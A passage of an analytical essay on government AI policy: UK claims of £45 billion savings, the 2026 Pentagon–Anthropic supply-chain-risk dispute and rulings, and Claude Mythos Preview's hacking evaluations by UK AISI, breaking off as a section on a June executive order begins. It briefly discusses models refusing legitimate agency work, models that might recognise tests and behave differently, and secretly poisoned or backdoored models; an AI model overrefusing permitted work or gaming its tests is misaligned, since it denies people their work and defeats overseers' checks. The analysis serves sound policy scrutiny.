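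Even at face value, 26 minutes is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day, much less than the fifth, or nearly 90 minutes, that the Tony Blair Institute predicted. Clark's letter contained a larger estimate, that AI could reduce baseline spending by 31%. The trials do not refute these forecasts, because Copilot is a general assistant and the forecasts also covered systems that would take over whole processes. But ministers who cited the Copilot result in support of the £45 billion figure would have been relying on a trial of a different kind of automation.

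### Who informed ministers

Ministers heard about AI's potential from many people who stood to gain from its adoption. By lgonza's count of ministerial meetings, the technology department heard mostly from industry. The government also signed memoranda of understanding on AI in public services with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. These give each company a standing opportunity to explain what its products could do, though they are not purchase contracts.

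Some advisers also moved between government and outside organisations. Gilbert told the Commons committee that she had left Downing Street in January 2025 to run a programme on AI for government, according to a hearing transcript published by UK Parliament. The Tony Blair Institute runs the programme jointly with the Ellison Institute of Technology, established by Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. She was still advising the technology department one day a week. Despite these connections, she called the £45 billion figure a guess, so knowing where an adviser works is not enough to predict what they will say.

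Kyle also used ChatGPT himself. In March 2025 journalists obtained records of his use through a freedom of information request, which showed that he had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The first question presupposes that adoption is too slow, and ChatGPT's developer had an interest in the answer. The records don't show whether the answers changed his mind or any decision.

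Microsoft had the most direct interest in the Copilot trial. It publicised the 26-minute figure and advertised a webinar, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, at which it and the Government Digital Service would present the findings together. A supplier can properly repeat a customer's favourable result, but a department deciding whether to buy Copilot would have been more likely to see the 26-minute figure than the business department's less favourable finding.

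None of this shows that a company invented or inflated the £45 billion. The bigger problem was that the government could not easily check suppliers' claims. In the technology department's survey, only 28% of respondents thought their organisation could monitor and improve its suppliers' performance. The government has technical experts at UK AISI, but they test frontier models for dangers, not for how much office work the models save. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, found that major digital programmes had often failed because government struggled to act as an "intelligent customer". The committee drew on a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

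### Whether the results changed the plans

The government kept expanding its use of AI after the business department published its evaluation in August 2025. In January 2026 it released a roadmap for digital government up to 2030. Middleton and Bellamy, two of the officials responsible, wrote in *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026) that 2025 was the year the most promising AI tools "started to scale". They also announced a new team that would use AI to shorten waiting times for public services. The Government Digital Service repeated the 26-minute figure in its benefits framework that year as an example of what AI tools were already achieving.

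Continuing to buy the tools may have been reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence costs £250 a year and an hour of an official's time is worth £25. The licence pays for itself if it saves ten useful hours a year, or less than three minutes a working day. The small savings in the business department's evaluation could be enough, if staff use the time well. A department can also cancel a licence if the tool disappoints. The results were a much stronger reason to revise the forecast of total savings than to stop using Copilot.

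The government revised its forecasts only partly. The 2026 framework separated cash savings from productivity gains, which ministers had not done with the £45 billion. But it also explains how to put a money value on time saved by multiplying the hours by average salaries, according to Global Government Forum's *UK outlines methods to quantify benefits of digital investment in government*. For the office of 17 people, this method would record one full salary as a benefit even if nobody left and the office did no more work.

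In June 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed "hype" as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the "supposed" £45 billion as its example. The committee thought that such projections confused and demoralised civil servants and led them to expect the government to reward over-optimism instead of "achievement and honesty". If it is right, an official who finds that an AI tool saves little has a reason to keep quiet about it, much as Robodebt's officials had reasons to keep quiet about the law. The business department's evaluation is a counterexample, since officials there published an unwelcome result.

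By then the Public Accounts Committee had identified a more basic problem. Its *Government services* (2025), published that December, found that departments tracked costs to control overall spending, which did not give them a detailed understanding of individual services. A department that does not know what a service cost before AI was introduced cannot work out what AI saved. In its June *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), the committee also complained that the government had marked several of the committee's recommendations on suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out.

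In October 2026, the government announced that departments had achieved £16 billion in efficiencies and savings in the financial year 2025–26, more than double their target (WiredGov, *£16 billion productivity boost delivers better value and better services for taxpayers*). Its examples included an AI tool that saves teachers about three hours of lesson planning a week and a digital assistant at the tax authority that freed about 400 staff for more complex work. The announcement gives no total for AI, and the £16 billion also includes savings from reorganising services, so it can't be used to test the £45 billion forecast.

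The same month, the government told the Commons committee that it could not publish departments' annual spending on digital transformation because its financial systems do not allow it. It promised only to consider improvements "over time", according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It had also abolished the technology department that produced the £45 billion estimate, and the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said it was no longer clear who was responsible for the programme. Gilbert had predicted in 2025 that nobody would ever be able to announce, "We've done the £45bn", and without spending figures nobody could establish how far short of it the government was.

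## The Pentagon's AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic, 2026

British ministers' estimate of £45 billion in savings made waiting for better evidence about AI look expensive. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the harm of waiting his main argument for deploying imperfectly aligned AI systems. Seven weeks later he ordered his department to designate Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, a national security risk because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its model Claude. Anthropic sued, and the government had to show federal judges what evidence it had.

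### Hegseth's memorandum

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum of 9 January, set out Hegseth's orders for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. He wanted an "AI-first" force that would use AI in everything from office work to "kill chain execution", the steps by which armed forces find and attack a target. One project would give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading American models.

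Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. He ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main projects deployed AI, and told officials to have the newest models in use within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline would be a primary criterion in future model purchases.

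He also called for a "wartime approach to blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing requirements among the obstacles, though the wording could also mean that he wanted to help testers work faster. A new board would meet every month and could waive any requirement that was not in statute, such as a test required only by the department's own rules.

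### The argument for speed

Hegseth's conclusion depends on four premises, which he defends only briefly: the US is in a race over military AI, speed will decide who wins, delay does more harm than misbehaving systems, and the armed forces can fix errors in the field.

Governments do compete over AI, and a government that expects its rivals to arm themselves with AI cannot count on them to wait. But Hegseth offered no evidence of how far any rival had got, and he expected the race to last for "the foreseeable future". People accept exceptional risks in an emergency partly because emergencies end. If this one does not end, officials can use the same argument every year to skip tests. A rival that learns of the policy may also hurry, which would intensify the race.

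The best reason to think that speed decides the outcome is that models improve so quickly. Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". At the rate of progress that Bengio and colleagues reported, a year-old model can complete coding tasks less than a third as long as the newest model can. The same trend is a much weaker argument against delays of a few weeks. A model 30 days behind can complete tasks about 91% as long, and one 90 days behind about 74% as long. Two more months of testing would set the department back, but far less than falling a year behind would. The setback would be larger if progress has sped up, and smaller if staff are slow to make use of a new model, as the British trials of Copilot suggest they may be.

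Delay can also lead to deaths. If an AI system would detect missiles that human operators miss, soldiers lack that protection until testing ends. Hegseth's ranking is also plausible for routine work, since a mistake in a draft supply report would do little harm and someone will probably catch it. However, he applied the same ranking to every use. A system that helps choose targets could kill civilians or widen a war through a single mistake, so the harm from misbehaviour could easily outweigh the harm from delay. Misbehaviour can also cause delay, because commanders who have seen a system fail may stop using it.

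To deal with errors, Hegseth wanted staff to try systems in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy could adapt. This helps because people doing real work will find some of the many faults that tests before release miss. He also required systems built from replaceable parts, which would let the department swap one model for another.

Field trials are a poor way to find rare faults, though. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses. A unit that tries it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. If three million staff then use the model once a day, the mistake will happen about 300 times a day. Updating the software cannot reverse a mistaken air strike. Hegseth's measures of success were the speed of deployment, the amount of use and the effect on missions. Measuring the effect on missions might reveal some failures, but he did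 not ask for a count of them.

### A claim about costs

Hegseth's sentence on alignment compares losses, and it fits almost any belief about how well aligned the models are. In the terms of the decision rule, he judges that *D*, the loss from waiting, is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected loss from misbehaviour. If *L* is 90, an official who thinks a model has a 99% chance of behaving acceptably expects to lose 0.9, and will agree with Hegseth if *D* is 1. An official who puts the chance at 50% expects to lose 45, and will agree with him if *D* is 50. Test results could change either official's mind only if that official had decided how much misbehaviour was too much, and Hegseth set no such limit.

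Even a leader who would deploy a system without testing it can gain from a test. In the earlier example, a leader with *p* at 0.80 who put the harm from waiting at 20 had a threshold of 0.70 and released the model. Suppose this leader first runs the reliable test, which 80% of misaligned systems and 5% of aligned ones fail. A failure lowers *p* to 0.20, so the leader holds the model back. This happens in 20 cases out of 100 and saves 50 units each time, so the test is worth a delay that does up to 10 units of harm. The test would be worthless only to a leader who would deploy the model even after it failed, which would require the harm from waiting to exceed 70.

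So Hegseth's ranking does not imply that the department should cut tests. Cutting them would also remove its main way to learn, before an accident, whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular job.

### "Objectivity" and lawful use

Under a different heading, "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and connected this with his opposition to diversity programmes. He gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become another primary criterion for buying models. He also wanted models free of suppliers' usage restrictions, and gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts.

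These two demands match two of the looser senses in which officials use "alignment", political neutrality and service to the government's interests. Objectivity is worth testing because intelligence analysts need models that will report unwelcome facts, and researchers also count honesty as part of alignment. However, Hegseth set a deadline for measuring neutrality but not for measuring whether models stay within their instructions.

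He also treated two kinds of limit together. A developer can train a model to refuse a task, or it can leave the model able to do the task and have the customer agree by contract not to request it. Removing that contract term does not change what the model can do or how reliably it does it.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was by then an established military supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the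 analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving each strike.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

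Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, the company believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results might not have ended its objections.

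Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He objected that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

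### Whether Claude was reliable enough

Hegseth's reply did not answer Anthropic's claim about weapons, because a model can be too unreliable for a lawful use. Other suppliers' silence on the issue is weak evidence that Anthropic was wrong, since a company that wants the contract has a reason to keep quiet and may not have studied the question.

Anthropic's claim deserved some weight, since a developer knows its model's training and past failures better than a customer can. The claim also went against the company's immediate financial interest, although Anthropic promotes itself as a careful developer and so had something to gain from refusing. Lin's account of the dispute includes Amodei's explanations but no measured error rates for Claude in an autonomous weapon or for a human operator doing the same job. Without both figures, outsiders can't say how large the gap was or whether it was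 closing. A joint trial could have compared the model with trained operators on recordings of past engagements, including rare, confusing ones.

Officials had a stronger argument about control. Elected leaders answer for how the country fights, and Amodei accepted in a public statement on 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Michael told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be a serious weakness in an emergency. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

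This is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. But it is not evidence about how reliable Claude is.

### The ban and the war in Iran

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei refused the terms. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and promised a "more patriotic service".

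Both men took the company's politics and its refusal as signs of how far they could trust it, and neither alleged that Claude had failed at anything. Their concern was closer to the neutrality and loyalty senses of "alignment" than to the technical one. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented.

According to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), The Washington Post reported on 4 March, five days after the ban, that US forces were using Claude in the war against Iran. The phase-out allowed this. Commanders may have valued the model highly or had nothing ready to replace it. Either way, they were relying on Claude in combat while their department was declaring its supplier a danger. The report is not evidence that Claude performed well or that anyone used it in an autonomous weapon.

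### The fear of tampering

Michael made the Pentagon's technical case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" with possible hidden biases or backdoors.

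In the Anthropic dispute, the analysis came after the decision, whereas Robodebt's officials had evidence before ministers decided and kept it from them. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's memorandum followed on the Monday. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation.

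Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector business, and the government offered no evidence to contradict them. Once the company hands over a finished model, it cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot interfere with the model. Before the military uses a new version, the department and its cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real work.

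A deployed Claude model also does not change by itself. The developer cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. This answers Michael's worry about drift but is a problem for Hegseth's plan to correct errors within days. Engineers can quickly change the instructions and software around a model, but they may have to wait for a new model to remove a tendency that came from training.

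The government's position changed within a week. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second statement on 24 March he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The department now worried that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version of Claude.

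No test can completely rule out tampering by a supplier. If models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, a supplier could in principle train one to pass the Pentagon's checks and fail later. Lin gave this possibility little weight, because the government had not shown that its tests were inadequate and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's technology had found any tampering. She might have been more cautious about what tests can detect. But her other argument holds even if the tests are weak. Any AI supplier could tamper with its model, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon's best protection against tampering, by Anthropic or any other supplier, is the kind of testing that Hegseth had listed among the areas where blockers should be removed.

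That left only the department's distrust of Anthropic in particular. In his memorandum, Michael attributed the increased risk to the company's terms, its demand for an "approval role", its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its questions about one military operation. Those questions amounted to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another supplier. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in that operation.

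Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon is poor evidence that the company would secretly sabotage its models. A saboteur would do better to sign whatever terms the Pentagon wanted, so a public refusal should, if anything, make sabotage seem less likely. The government could reply that a company with strong moral views is more likely to act on them in secret. But suppose, with invented figures, that one AI supplier in 1,000 would tamper with its models, and that saboteurs are ten times as likely as honest suppliers to quarrel in public. The chance that a supplier who quarrels is a saboteur would still be only about one in 100. That risk might justify choosing a different supplier for a weapons system, where sabotage would be disastrous, but it would not justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

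Officials' conduct also casts doubt on how firmly they believed that Anthropic might commit sabotage. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic hostile, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. New contract terms would not stop a saboteur, so the email is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. By April, other officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

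Lin concluded that the assessment was based on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. The company did not learn of the government's objections until it sued. The claim about mid-operation interference was corrected during the court case, but the department kept the designation and found another reason for it.

### The rulings in California

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin heard the California case and, after a hearing on 24 March, temporarily blocked both the designation and Trump's order to agencies. *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon's 'Orwellian notion'* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes her as writing that if the concern was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude".

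In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which she read as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Before using this law, the defence secretary must decide that no less intrusive measure would work and explain to Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth had stated that conclusion without discussing any alternatives. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

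The government won on some points, including a separation-of-powers claim. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic also won its challenge to eight other agencies' final orders to stop using its products, but that the Pentagon remained free to end the relationship by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed the March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the other case was decided.

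### The D.C. Circuit case

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". This resembles Hegseth's argument, since both rely on the harm of obstructing the military in wartime.

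At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had kept Claude out of autonomous weapons for much the same reason. Unpredictability is a sound reason for caution about any AI model, but it does not show that Anthropic was a worse supplier than the others.

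On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the outcome depended largely on differences between the two laws.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest wording | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
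| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes, in Lin's reading | No, in the majority's reading |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. On his reading, the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" further manipulation.

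This fear is more plausible than the one in Michael's memorandum because it doesn't require a backdoor. Trained refusals sometimes obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the California record suggests that the agency suspected malice. By contrast, Lin found that the two limits in dispute with the Pentagon were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

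The majority's reading could apply to many developers besides Anthropic. Alignment training changes what a model will do, including which requests it refuses. If that counts as manipulation, much of the work that makes a model safer could also make its developer a potential supply chain risk, and the defence secretary would have wide discretion over which developers to exclude. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

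Hegseth responded to the ruling with "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", and his spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it "completely validates the Department's position". The ruling supports the department's authority more than its beliefs. Judges asked whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable and within the law, and left him to balance the risks of a new technology. Neither court decided whether Claude could be trusted in an autonomous weapon.

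The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling against the parallel designation remained in effect, so the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic did not return. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November 2026.

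## Claude Mythos Preview and the White House's turn to testing, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, while the Pentagon was in court defending its designation of Anthropic, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at hacking for general release. Eight weeks later President Trump, whose administration had opposed AI safety rules, signed an executive order asking officials to design a process for testing such models before release. In between, senior officials changed their minds about what AI models could do and how criminals might use them.

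### The administration's earlier position

President Joe Biden had instructed AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Three days later, he revoked other policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" (order reproduced by Counsel Stack). Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 (reproduced by Chiang) that the AI race was "America's to win". That December, Trump told federal agencies to challenge states' AI regulations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). On 20 March 2026, less than three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, the White House published a plan for AI legislation that would largely leave companies free to outpace their Chinese rivals, according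 to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

Officials were blunter in speeches. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

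Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, questioned the motives of the companies that gave warnings. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening officials into passing rules that would hold back its competitors.

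The administration therefore held three beliefs that supported one another. Officials thought regulation would make the US lose its lead over China, which raises *D*, the loss from waiting. They also thought the dangers were exaggerated. Sacks, at least, thought companies exaggerated them on purpose, so a warning from Anthropic would not have changed his mind. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Action Plan, told The Hill (2026) that some officials had also predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI progress would level off.

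UK AISI, a government body with no commercial interest in AI, had evidence against a plateau. In November 2025 it estimated that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An American official who followed those figures would have expected a model like Mythos fairly soon.

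### What Anthropic claimed

Hackers need to find a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software, and then develop an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of it. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview could do both in "every major operating system and every major web browser". The company also said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

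Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so they could fix their products before attackers had a similar model. Herrera and Nolan report that the company chose the second group in consultation with US security agencies.

### UK AISI's test

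The UK's AI Security Institute soon published an independent check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute gave the model hacking exercises that required breaking into a deliberately flawed system and retrieving a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A real attack involves many such steps in sequence, so UK AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

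In May the institute reported that a newer version had finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The model probably had not gained abilities in the month since its launch, although *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) presents the result as a sign that it had. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had the stronger version from 7 April, and some early tests used a weaker one. The May report therefore gave officials a better measurement of a model that already existed. Ten attempts are too few to establish how much better the newer version was at the first simulation, though its success at the second is clearer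 evidence of a difference.

Mythos Preview had an easier task than a real attacker would. UK AISI gave it access to a network that had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had been given access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Large banks are among the best-defended targets, so the test provided little evidence about the institutions that most worried the Treasury. Because the testers told the model to attack, the results show its capability but not whether it would attack on its own initiative.

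### The sceptics' case

Critics argued that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend and that Anthropic had oversold it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several hacking benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. AISLE, a security start-up, said that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview after other AI tools had scanned their code. The model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did notably better than the earlier tools.

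Epoch AI weighed these objections on 11 June and accepted about half. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them measuring how well models develop exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. The two models had looked equal partly because some comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos and partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests.

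The sceptics had a stronger case on finding vulnerabilities. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but the companies may have found more flaws because they were searching harder, as Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were dangerous than from finding more flaws.

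For a government, the dispute was mostly about timing. If a model was seven months ahead of a steady trend, the leading models would have the same abilities by about November 2026 anyway. If the sceptics were right, the government had already been facing the same danger for some time without noticing, which gave it little reason to do less about it. The sceptics' argument was stronger as an objection to treating Anthropic as uniquely dangerous.

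### Who told the officials

Anthropic gave the first warnings. It said publicly that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and an unnamed Anthropic official told The Hill that the company had briefed senior officials before the release.

The best-documented meeting took place on 7 April, the day of the announcement, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said Bessent had gone through the cyber risks with the bankers. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites unnamed sources for the guest list, which included the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. Some of those sources took Powell's presence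 as a sign that the officials feared for the whole financial system rather than continuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

Financial institutions also warned Bessent about threats to the Federal Reserve's systems for sending money between banks, after which he took a larger part in AI policy, according to unnamed sources cited in Mueller (2026), *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic. The Treasury did not comment. In public, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" and said Americans should worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*.

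Vance's role is less certain. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that he and Bessent questioned the heads of several technology companies a week before the release. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes a call in April, prompted by what Mythos could do, and says that Vance had become increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on the model. The two articles may describe the same call or different ones.

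On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The White House and Anthropic both confirmed that the meeting was productive and was about working together. An unnamed source in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) said that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use the company's technology. Officials' belief in the model's capability had evidently outweighed their distrust of its developer, at least outside the Pentagon.

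Members of Congress had no part in the order, but they reacted too. According to Rep. Min's office, many of them brought up Mythos at the House roundtable on 16 April, and the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee.

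Bessent, Vance, the bankers and the legislators had all learned about Mythos directly or indirectly from Anthropic, so their shared alarm was not independent confirmation that the model was dangerous. The government did begin to collect its own evidence. By the end of April, staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, were reportedly testing the model and impressed by how quickly it found flaws. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber agency, still had no access in April, according to GZERO Media.

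### From informal requests to an order

The White House first tried to control the model informally. In late April it asked Anthropic not to widen access, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Transformer. The proposed expansion would have raised the number of companies with access from about 50 to 120, according to Platformer. Officials feared that the model would fall into the wrong hands and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to also serve the government. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

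No law gave the White House this power, and no published standard determined when it would object. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Anthropic could have refused, but that would have further damaged its relations with a government that was already fighting it in court.

In early May, officials told The New York Times that they were considering a formal review of new models, perhaps similar to Britain's, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The executive order took longer. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) cites unnamed officials who said Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect the financial system. Trump pulled an earlier version of the order because of concerns that it could make American AI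 less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A draft asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico; the final order reduced this to 30 days.

### What the order of 2 June provides

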